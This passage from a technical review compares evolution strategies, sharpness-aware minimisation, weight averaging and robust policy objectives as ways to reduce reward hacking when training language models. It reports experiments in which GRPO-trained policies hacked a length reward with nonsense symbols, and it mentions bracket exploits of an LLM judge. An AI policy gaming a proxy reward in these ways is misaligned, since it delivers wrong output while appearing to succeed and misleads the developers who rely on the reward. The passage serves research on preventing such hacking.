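$$\nabla J_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big].$$

The ES update estimates this expectation from $N$ samples. Subtracting the mean score does not change the expected direction, because the noise averages to zero, and dividing by the standard deviation changes only the step length. Averaging lowers the reward at a peak in proportion to the peak's total curvature, as in the earlier expansion of the averaged reward.

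With greedy decoding, this smoothing makes training possible. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every token the same, so a single model's score stays constant until a token changes and then jumps, which makes its gradient zero almost everywhere. Averaging the score over noisy copies of the model turns the jumps into slopes. GRPO gets its gradient by sampling tokens at random, so it also optimises an average, but over different outputs from the same weights.

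When all 30 copies score almost the same, standardising the scores also brings back the "illusory advantage" that Wang and colleagues identified in GRPO.

ES uses larger noise than finite differences, a standard method that estimates a gradient from very small shifts in the weights. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) stress that ES does not aim to approximate the gradient at a single setting of the weights. They trained a network of nearly 167,000 weights with both methods, and ES produced networks that were more robust to changes in their weights.

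Lehman and colleagues contrast ES with finite differences whose shifts are too small to smooth the reward. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that the two estimates become identical as the number of copies grows, but its finite differences use the same random shifts as ES, so both estimates follow the reward averaged over noise of that size. Its argument therefore does not apply to Lehman and colleagues' comparison.

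### A test with short answers

Qiu and colleagues looked for reward hacking while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer concisely. The reward for an answer $y$ was

$$R = -\,\big|\mathrm{len}(y)-\mathrm{len}(s)\big|,$$

where $s$ is the shortest correct answer and $\mathrm{len}$ counts characters. For "Name one primary color", $s$ is "Red". The reward ignores whether the answer is right, so any three symbols score as well as "Red".

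The researchers trained on two prompts, a sum and a question about whether penguins can fly, and tested on eight other questions, sampling 20 answers to each. ES and GRPO generated the same number of answers per prompt over 1,000 iterations, and each run had four repetitions with different random seeds. The researchers ran GRPO both without a KL penalty and with each of ten penalty strengths between 0.01 and 1.

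The table lists the settings with an average reward above 0.85. A reward of 1 means the ideal length, and 0 means an error of 2,000 characters. The length errors are calculated from the rewards.

| Training | Reward | Average length error | KL divergence | Hacking observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 266 characters | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 258 characters | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
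| GRPO, $\lambda = 0.0167$ | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 178 characters | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, $\lambda = 0.0464$ | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 238 characters | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, $\sigma = 0.001$ | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 222 characters | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, $\sigma = 0.0015$ | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 162 characters | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsensical symbols when it had no KL penalty or the weakest one. ES never did, even though it had no KL penalty. The best ES setting earned slightly more reward than the best GRPO setting, with about half the KL divergence. The difference in reward corresponds to only 16 characters and is smaller than the variation between GRPO runs. ES's advantages in consistency and KL divergence are clearer.

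The GRPO figures are hard to interpret because the averages in the first two rows exclude runs that hacked the reward, and Qiu and colleagues do not report how many they excluded. This exclusion may explain why GRPO without a penalty has the lowest KL divergence of the four GRPO settings, even though a penalty should reduce the divergence.

The lack of hacking with ES is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two ES settings in the table cover only eight runs. If each run had a one-in-five chance of hacking the reward, all eight would still be clean about 17% of the time.

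The researchers knew the correct answers to all eight test questions but did not report accuracy. They used KL divergence to judge whether the model had kept its original abilities, and stated that this measure correlates strongly with question-answering performance. A low KL divergence makes nonsense unlikely, but it does not show that the short answers were correct.

This exploit was also easy to prevent. A KL penalty of 0.0167 was enough, and GRPO still reached a reward of 0.911. Nonsense of the ideal length earns no more than an honest answer of the same length, so a defence only has to break the tie in favour of honest answers. The brackets that exploited the judge on GSM8K, by contrast, earned high scores for wrong answers, which makes such an exploit much harder to suppress. Qiu and colleagues did not test ES with a learned reward model or a judge.

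### Whether the noise prevented the hacking

Qiu and colleagues argue that evolution strategies optimise a distribution of solutions, while reinforcement learning optimises a single one. They suggest that a single set of weights that hacks the reward usually has few nearby weights that also score well, so its average reward over noisy copies would be low. This is the same as the argument for flat weights, but with random noise instead of the worst-case shift.

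The exploit in their experiment does not obviously fit this argument. Every string of the right length earns the full reward, so an extremely wide range of text exploits it. Smoothing could remove the exploit only if very few settings of the weights produced such strings. A simple test would be to add noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ to one of the GRPO models that had learned to write symbols and to one that wrote short honest answers. If the explanation is right, the first model should lose much more reward.

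Greedy decoding is another possible explanation. GRPO samples tokens at random, so it occasionally produces an unlikely symbol. If that answer happens to be short, GRPO makes the symbol more likely. An ES copy outputs only its most likely tokens, so nonsense affects training only if a weight change makes it the most likely answer. Qiu and colleagues also mention that sampling at every token raises the chance of finding an exploit. If so, ES would avoid the exploit because it rarely found it, even if the exploit's average reward was high.

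ES and GRPO also differ in step size. At the two lowest of four learning rates, GRPO barely changed the model's rewards. It produced very short answers only with high learning rates and a weak KL penalty, the same settings in which it hacked. For ES, the researchers always set $\alpha = \sigma/2$, so they never varied the noise and the step size separately. Keeping $\alpha$ fixed while reducing $\sigma$ would show whether hacking returns as the smoothing disappears.

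Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they still lack direct evidence that smoothing explains the difference. They cite earlier work by Lehman and colleagues to support the claim that ES resists reward hacking. But a policy that is robust to changes in its weights can still hack the reward if it uses one of the broad exploits discussed earlier.

### Later comparisons with GRPO

Two 2026 comparisons of ES and GRPO differ on how well ES performs. Neither was designed to test reward hacking, but both are relevant to interpreting the conciseness experiment.

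Qiu and colleagues reported that, for all seven models they tested, ES beat every reinforcement learning method they tried on Countdown, a task where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES code but found that GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four tasks. They ran GRPO with VERL, a software library that Qiu and colleagues had also used for some of their GRPO runs.

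With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Countdown, ES reached similar accuracy in both papers, 16.8% and 15.2%. GRPO reached at most 14.9% in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues and 37.6% in those by Abdi and colleagues. Both groups ran GRPO with VERL, so the difference probably comes from the settings. The hacking in the conciseness experiment might depend on those settings too.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, report results more favourable to ES. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately on four tasks, with no KL penalty for either method. ES was more accurate than GRPO on three tasks after 100 iterations and on all four after 300. On Countdown, ES reached 75.1% after 100 iterations and 78.6% after 300, compared with 74.5% for GRPO.

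They also trained on the tasks one after another and measured how far the weights moved. After four tasks, ES had moved the weights 173 units from their starting point, and GRPO only 1.84. Abdi and colleagues found a larger gap on Countdown, where ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO after 500 iterations. So if ES resists reward hacking, it does not do so by keeping the weights near their starting point.

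Most of that distance is a random walk. If the scores contained no information about the noise, each update would add random noise of typical size $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$ to every weight. After $T$ updates of a model with $d$ weights, Hoy and colleagues calculate, the squared distance from the start would be about

$$\|\Delta\theta\|^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\, d\, T}{N}.$$

With their settings of $\alpha = 0.00075$ and $N = 30$, and about 4 billion weights, this gives a distance of 87 after 100 iterations and 173 after 400. They measured 87.28 and 173.00. Almost all of the movement is therefore leftover noise, and the part that improves the score is small.

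The random part seems to do little harm to performance on the training tasks. When Hoy and colleagues mixed the ES and GRPO weights in different proportions, accuracy did not drop sharply at any mixture. But the noise affects other tasks. Training on mathematics with ES changed the model's outputs on chemistry questions by a KL divergence of 0.62, compared with 0.01 for GRPO. The low KL divergence in the conciseness experiment was measured on short questions much like those in training, so it may not extend to the model's other abilities.

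The random walk could also help ES remove narrow exploits. An exploit that needs precisely tuned weights would have to survive the noise that each update leaves behind, as well as the temporary noise in the 30 copies. Nobody has tested this, and the residual noise could equally damage a useful skill that depends on precise weights.

### Random against worst-case noise

None of the reward-hacking experiments described so far compares random weight noise with a worst-case shift of the same size. Deng and colleagues compared SAM with gradient regularisation, but not with ES. Ackermann and colleagues used random shifts only to measure sharpness, and Qiu and colleagues compared ES with methods that do not perturb the weights.

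Comparing ES noise with gradient regularisation at equal sizes would also be less informative than it sounds, because size can be measured across all the weights together or along a single direction. In a model with 7 billion weights, ES noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ has a total length of about 84. Ackermann and colleagues' settings limit the shift in gradient regularisation to a length of 0.01, so the ES noise is about 8,400 times as long. In any single direction, however, the ES noise typically moves the weights by only 0.001, a tenth of that limit.

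Suppose again that a reward peak curves equally sharply, with curvature $a$, in 100 directions and is flat in the rest. The two kinds of noise lower the reward at the peak by

$$\text{random: } \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 \times 100\,a = 0.00005\,a, \qquad \text{worst case: } \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 a = 0.00005\,a.$$

The random noise and the worst-case shift lower the reward at this peak by the same amount, even though the noise is far longer. If the noise also had a total length of 0.01, it would lower the reward by only one 70-millionth as much as the shift does. A fairer experiment would choose the two sizes so that both lower an honest policy's reward by the same amount, and then check which one lowers an exploit's reward more.

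Random noise should work better against peaks that curve in very many directions, while a worst-case shift should work better against peaks that are much sharper in a few directions. The worst-case shift also takes far less computation per update, because ES has to generate answers from 30 copies of the model.

### Averaging reward models and policies

Weight averaging combines several trained models into one by averaging their weights. It uses the accidental differences between training runs in much the same way that other methods use deliberate noise. Runs that start from the same pretrained model usually end close enough together for the average to work well. For example, Hoy and colleagues found a smooth path between ES and GRPO.

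Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) applied this to reward models in *WARM*. They fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model on the same preferences, with different training settings, and averaged their weights. For $M$ reward models with weights $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_M$ that are close together, a first-order expansion gives

$$r_{\bar\phi}(x) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r_{\phi_m}(x), \qquad \bar\phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_m.$$

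The combined model therefore scores an output roughly as the average of all $M$ models would, but takes no more computation than one of them. If one of five reward models scores answers with stray brackets five points too high and the others do not, the average is only about one point too high. If all five score flattering answers three points too high, the average is also three points too high.

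Averaging reward models therefore removes errors that differ between runs, including broad ones, while noise in the samples or the policy's weights removes narrow errors, including those that other reward models share. The two approaches could complement each other, but neither would correct a broad error that every reward model learned from the same preference data.

In WARM's summarisation experiments, a language-model judge preferred the summaries of a policy trained with the averaged reward model 79.4% of the time over those of a policy trained with a single reward model. Over-optimisation also began later with the averaged reward model, as measured by a separate control reward model used as the gold model. Averaging delays over-optimisation but does not prevent it, because the policy can still learn errors that the reward models share.

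The follow-up, *WARP* (2024), averages policies. It works in rounds:

1. Several copies of the policy train separately. Each pays a KL penalty for moving away from a running average of its own recent weights.
2. The trainer merges the trained policies into one.
3. It moves the merged weights part of the way back towards the starting policy, and uses the result to begin the next round.

The running average is a gradual version of the reference resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested. Merging policies weakens changes that only one of them learned. If one of four policies learns an exploit, a simple average keeps only a quarter of the resulting weight change, which may be too little for the exploit to work. Merging preserves the exploit if all four learn it. Li and colleagues' results with a small transformer suggest that exploits that work on many prompts are the most likely to appear in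 every policy.

WARP's main result is a higher reward than ordinary training achieves at the same KL divergence. This shows more efficient optimisation, but it is only indirect evidence of less hacking because the reward comes from the proxy. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists improved versions of WARM and WARP among the methods used to train the models, but does not measure how much either reduced over-optimisation.

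### Weight noise for exploration

Some training methods add noise to a policy's weights to make its behaviour more varied. In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2018), Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues did this with policies for games and control tasks. They kept the same noise for a whole attempt at the task, so the policy explored consistently instead of making a separate random choice at each step. They then used an ordinary reinforcement learning method to train the policy on the results.

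*Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (Hao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ESRL, which uses weight noise to train language models without known answers. ESRL makes several noisy copies of a policy and samples one answer from each. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise. The trainer then raises or lowers the probability of each answer under the policy without noise, with a KL penalty against the original model.

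ES uses the noise in its update, moving the weights towards the shifts that scored well. ESRL uses the noise only to generate answers and then discards it, so the trainer does not directly optimise the reward averaged over noisy weights. Several noisy copies must produce the same answer for it to win the vote, but a mistake that most copies share also wins.

ESRL raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 28.1% to 37.0% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 55.1% to 62.4% for Qwen3-8B. The best competing methods reached 31.7% and 60.2%. Hao and colleagues also ran ordinary ES on four models, and average accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +1.4 points. ESRL's gains are real improvements in accuracy because the benchmarks have known answers. They support weight noise as a source of varied answers, but they do not test whether it prevents a policy from exploiting a faulty reward.

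## Effects on stability, diversity and later fine-tuning

Perturbing a policy's weights may also help it cope with disturbances, give more varied answers, or keep more of what it learned when a developer fine-tunes it again. These effects have little to do with faulty rewards, and the studies of them were not designed to measure reward hacking. Their results are therefore better evidence for perturbation as a general training method than as a defence against reward hacking.

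### Disturbed actions in control tasks

Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated tasks in which a policy repeatedly observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. They proved that flat weights make these actions, such as the force a motor applies, robust. Ackermann and colleagues adapted the proof to other outputs. In both versions, where the output responds weakly to the weights, the proof covers only small errors in the output.

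Lee and Yoon also argue that a policy that tolerates disturbed actions copes better with changes in the environment and in the reward. For example, suppose an action $a$ increases a cart's speed by $a$, and a headwind then reduces it by 0.1. The cart moves as it would in still air with the action $a - 0.1$, so a policy that tolerates that error in every action can also handle the headwind. The same reasoning applies to a new reward function that scores each action as the old one would have scored a slightly different action. It doesn't apply to changes that aren't equivalent to a small error in the action, such as a new obstacle.

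In their simulations, flatter rewards consistently made policies more robust to disturbed actions and to changes in the environment or reward function. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as SAM applied to PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm.

The tests with altered reward functions come closest to testing for reward hacking, because a policy trained on one reward has to do well on another. But an exploit typically takes advantage of a proxy reward that is very wrong on particular outputs, whereas these tests moderately change the whole reward function.

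### More varied answers

In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) applied SAM to language models to counter a side effect of training on checkable answers. GRPO tends to favour correct solutions the policy already produces often, and rarer correct solutions can almost disappear. *Flat-RLVR* calls this "distribution sharpening", which refers to the probabilities of answers, not the sharpness of the reward.

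They measure the effect with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K},$$

averaged over all problems. They sampled 256 answers to each problem. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy, and Pass@256 is the share of problems that the model solved at least once.

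Pass@1 and Pass@256 can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy solves an easy problem 90% of the time and never solves a hard one, while another solves the easy problem 80% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. The first policy has the higher Pass@1, 45% against 41%. But the second would almost certainly solve the hard problem at least once in 256 attempts, so its Pass@256 is about 99.7%, compared with 50% for the first.

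Flat-RLVR uses a SAM update at every tenth step and ordinary updates otherwise. Like Ackermann and colleagues, it reuses the sampled answers when it computes the gradient at the shifted weights. However, it keeps GRPO's usual importance-sampling correction. In the earlier example, a shift lowered the chance of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.8, and the estimated slope without the correction stayed at 0.09. With the correction it is

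$$0.9 \times \tfrac{0.8}{0.9} \times 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{0.2}{0.1} \times (-0.9) \times (-0.8) = 0.16,$$

which is the true slope. Flat-RLVR is therefore closer to flattening the expected reward, although Ackermann and colleagues usually got better results on summarisation without the correction.

The correction also suggests why SAM might preserve variety. The shift in weights makes high-scoring answers less likely and low-scoring ones more likely. An update computed at the shifted weights therefore tends to raise the probability of good answers less, and lower that of bad answers more, than an ordinary update would. The increase shrinks most for the answers that an ordinary update would have raised most, which should leave more probability for rarer solutions.

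Kim and colleagues try to prove this by comparing the probabilities of a common correct answer and a rare one. They show that the gap between them grows no faster with SAM than with GRPO if the total effect of the flatness correction outweighs the remaining terms. That condition is equivalent to the conclusion, so the proof does not establish when SAM helps. Their measurements are more useful, and show that during training on MATH, the gap grew less with SAM and the rare correct answers kept more of their probability.

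### Results for Pass@1 and Pass@256

The researchers tested SAM with GRPO and with DAPO and CISPO, two variants that limit updates differently. The first seven rows of the table are averages over five sets of mathematics problems, and the last row is for MBPP, a set of basic programming problems. All figures are percentages, averaged over three seeds.

| Model and method | Pass@1 without SAM | Pass@1 with SAM | Pass@256 without SAM | Pass@256 with SAM |
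| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 15.6 | 15.2 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO | 16.3 | 16.3 | 65.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, CISPO | 15.7 | 15.6 | 65.5 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO | 6.5 | 6.5 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, DAPO | 6.7 | 6.4 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, CISPO | 6.7 | 6.6 | 47.4 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GRPO | 18.5 | 18.2 | 59.4 | 61.4 |
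| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, GRPO, MBPP | 56.7 | 54.5 | 85.6 | 89.6 |

SAM raised Pass@256 in all eight comparisons and never raised Pass@1, but most of the individual differences are uncertain. For GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the 95% intervals for Pass@256 overlap, at 64.8 ± 3.7 without SAM and 67.3 ± 3.0 with it. Another table in the paper gives narrower intervals for the same averages. On most of the individual test sets, the wider intervals are about 2.5 times as wide as the narrower ones, as they would be if the narrower figures were standard deviations.

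A few problems also account for much of the gain. The average weights every test set equally, although MATH500 has 500 problems and each year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30. In the same comparison, Pass@256 fell by 0.2 points on MATH500 and rose by 7.8 points, or just over two problems, on AIME 2026. The AIME 2026 result accounted for about 60% of the rise in the average.

The evidence is clearer on MBPP, where the intervals for Pass@256 do not overlap. Before training, the model had a Pass@1 of 42.3% and a Pass@256 of 91.5%. GRPO lowered Pass@256 by 5.9 points. SAM recovered about two thirds of that loss but lost about 15% of GRPO's gain in Pass@1. Stopping GRPO early might give a similar compromise, but Kim and colleagues do not compare it with SAM.

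Early stopping would explain the mathematics results less completely. Averaged over the five test sets, GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost 6.3% of problems that the original model could solve and gained 5.4% that it could not. With SAM, the model lost 2.8% and gained 6.3%. Less training would reduce the share of problems lost, but it would not usually increase the share gained.

Changing the advantages can also preserve variety. F-GRPO, which gives less weight to problems that the policy usually solves, reached a Pass@256 of 65.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, below SAM's 67.3%. On the Llama model, the two methods were almost equal at 50.3% and 50.4%, and F-GRPO had a slightly higher Pass@1.

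Greater variety does not necessarily make a policy less likely to hack a reward. In the theory behind Flat-RLVR, an answer is correct if the checker accepts it, so SAM could help preserve a rare exploit that the checker accepts, just as it preserves a rare legitimate solution.

### When the perturbation is too strong

Plain SAM was much less successful than the adapted version. In one comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it lowered Pass@1 from 15.2% to 9.8% and raised Pass@256 only from 63.1% to 64.6%. Kim and colleagues made three changes:

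- They gradually reduced the perturbation radius during training, from 0.01 to 0.002.
- They made the radius smaller when fewer of the batch's answers were correct.
- They subtracted the average from each row of a layer's gradient, both before the shift and before the update.

With all three changes, Pass@1 was 15.0% and Pass@256 was 67.5%. Adjusting the radius for the success rate made the most difference by itself, bringing Pass@1 back to 15.5%. In a separate GSM8K run with a half-billion-parameter model, the training reward fell to zero partway through unless the researchers gradually reduced the radius.

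Using SAM every five steps instead of every ten raised Pass@K further when $K$ was large, but noticeably lowered Pass@1. This trade-off might be acceptable to a developer who plans to sample many answers and check them, but probably not to one who shows users a single answer.

As with gradient regularisation, the second gradient added little training time. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary step took 90.17 seconds and a SAM step took 90.56, an increase of 0.43%. Since only one step in ten used SAM, the average increase was about 0.04%.

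Kim and colleagues also checked whether SAM had made the policy flatter. They added Gaussian noise to the weights in proportion to their size and measured the average rise in the GRPO loss on 32 fixed prompts. The loss rose by 0.4434 for the ordinary policy and 0.0598 for the one trained with SAM, about a sevenfold difference. However, a prompt contributes nothing to this measure if all six of its sampled answers receive the same score. Part of the difference could therefore come from how many prompts had answers with different scores under each policy, and they do not report those counts.

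### Keeping earlier training through later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model several times. Someone might train it to refuse harmful requests and later adapt it to mathematics, and the later training can weaken the refusals. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, try to prepare the policy for this during the earlier stage. Their method, FRPO, maximises the lowest expected reward among all policies close to the current one:

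$$\max_\theta\; \min_{Q:\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[r(x,c)\big].$$

Here $Q$ stands for the policy after later fine-tuning, and the limit $\rho$ applies to the average KL divergence over prompts. FRPO also keeps the usual KL penalty against a reference model. The worst policy in the neighbourhood has a simple form,

$$Q(x\mid c) \propto \pi_\theta(x\mid c)\,e^{-r(x,c)/\lambda},$$

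where $\lambda$ now sets the size of the neighbourhood, and a smaller $\lambda$ allows larger changes. This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with the sign of the reward reversed. The trainer can therefore maximise

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{-r(x,c)/\lambda}\big]$$

without ever constructing $Q$. When $\lambda$ is large, this is approximately the average reward minus its variance divided by $2\lambda$.

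For example, suppose one policy always gets a reward of 0.8, while another gets 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest. The second has a higher average reward, 0.9. With $\lambda = 2$, its value under the FRPO objective is 0.87, so it still ranks higher. With $\lambda = 0.2$, its value drops to 0.45, below the first policy's 0.8, because later training could easily make the bad answers more common.

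FRPO defines its neighbourhood by KL divergence, while SAM uses a ball in weight space. Two weight shifts of the same length can have very different effects on the outputs. KL divergence depends only on the outputs, so FRPO avoids the scaling problem that Dinh and colleagues identified. But a KL neighbourhood can also include policies that no realistic fine-tuning would produce, such as one that picks the lowest-scoring answers to every prompt.

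FRPO does not perturb the weights during training, and Sabbaghi and colleagues report that it needs no more computation than GRPO. It uses only the scores of the current policy's answers, so if a policy earns the full reward by using the same exploit in every answer, FRPO treats it as perfectly flat because its reward has no variance.

### Mathematics after code, and safety after mathematics

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with GRPO and with FRPO at several values of $\lambda$. They then fine-tuned all the models on 25,000 coding examples with ordinary supervised training.

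| Method | MATH500 accuracy before code training | MATH500 accuracy after code training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 10$ | 73.0% | 44.5% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 4$ | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 2$ | 73.0% | 64.5% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 73.0% | 63.1% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 73.4% | 53.6% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 73.4% | 59.3% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 71.6% | 54.6% |

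With $\lambda = 2$, the model retained 22 points more mathematics accuracy than the GRPO model. It scored 62.4% on a programming benchmark, compared with GRPO's 62.5%, so its better retention of mathematics did not come from learning less about code.

The dip at $\lambda = 0.5$ is a reason for some caution. The averages cover three repetitions of the code training, but apparently only one earlier mathematics training run for each $\lambda$. Differences between the mathematics runs could explain some of the variation, although a 22-point gap is large.

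In the safety experiments, the researchers trained Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned them on general instructions or GSM8K. On two benchmarks of harmful requests, the models trained with FRPO stayed safer than those trained with GRPO. After GSM8K training, Mistral scored about the same with either method on mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and coding. FRPO's safety advantage also appeared across 48 combinations of later training settings. But when the later stage used reinforcement learning to make the models more helpful, a smaller $\lambda$ preserved more safety and slightly reduced the gain in helpfulness.

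The best $\lambda$ depends on how much the reward varies. The approximation for large $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda \approx \frac{\mathrm{std}(r)}{\sqrt{2\rho}}.$$

In the safety training, the reward's standard deviation was about 0.07, and most later fine-tuning moved the models by a KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 per token. These values give a $\lambda$ between 0.09 and 0.35. The researchers used 0.2, which also did best in their tests. For mathematics, the rewards varied about ten times as much, and the best $\lambda$ was also ten times as large.

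Sabbaghi and colleagues also found that, after GSM8K training, models trained with GRPO and SAM kept more of their safety reward than those trained with GRPO alone, but less than those trained with FRPO. The comparison somewhat favours FRPO because they tested many values of its $\lambda$ but report only a default radius of 0.05 for SAM.

A weaker KL penalty during the safety training also made the policy more robust later, provided it did not harm helpfulness. Keeping a policy close to its starting point can therefore prevent it from reaching a flatter region.

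### Weight shifts that change behaviour by a fixed amount

Mani and colleagues combine SAM's weight shift with a KL neighbourhood. They want an agent to avoid accidents while it is still learning, which researchers call safe exploration. Their method, SHAPO, shifts the weights in the direction that most lowers the agent's expected performance, but limits the change in its behaviour instead of the distance the weights move. For a small weight shift $\epsilon$, the KL divergence is approximately

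$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^\top F \epsilon,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the action probabilities respond to each combination of weights. The rest of the update works as in SAM.

In a simplified case with Gaussian actions, SHAPO makes the agent respond more strongly to rare bad actions than to rare good ones. For an action three standard deviations from the mean, with an advantage of −10 or +10, the ordinary gradient has a size of 30. With the radius used in the paper's illustration, SHAPO increases this to about 39 for the bad action and reduces it to about 23 for the good one.

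Across four simulated tasks and several existing methods, SHAPO improved safety, task performance or both. It did consistently better than the same method with ordinary SAM shifts, which limit only the distance in weight space. This agrees with the result for FRPO and suggests that shifts like SHAPO's are also worth testing against reward hacking.

### What stability means in each study

Stability can mean that repeated runs give similar results. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, reward varied much less across ES runs than across GRPO runs. Flat-RLVR shows no such pattern for SAM, which narrowed the interval for average Pass@256 in three of the six comparisons on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the Llama model and widened it in the other three. These intervals are unreliable because each setting had only three seeds.

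Stability can also mean that a run does not collapse late in training. Gradient regularisation prevented most of the collapse that Ackermann and colleagues saw with a language-model judge, but SAM caused a collapse on GSM8K when its radius stayed too large. FRPO also collapsed when Sabbaghi and colleagues left out a term that reduces random variation in the gradient, and the policy began to produce random tokens.

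Pass@256 measures only one form of variety in a finished policy, the range of problems it can solve. It does not measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point, which Kim and Sim measured for image generators. A policy could move a long way and still produce varied answers.

Lee and Yoon are concerned with disturbances while a finished policy is in use, and Mani and colleagues are concerned with accidents during learning. Sabbaghi and colleagues consider a policy stable if it keeps its earlier reward through later training. Keeping that reward is useful if it reflects what the developer wants. But developers may use further fine-tuning to remove an exploit they have discovered, and a policy trained to keep its proxy reward might keep the exploit too. None of these researchers tested that possibility.
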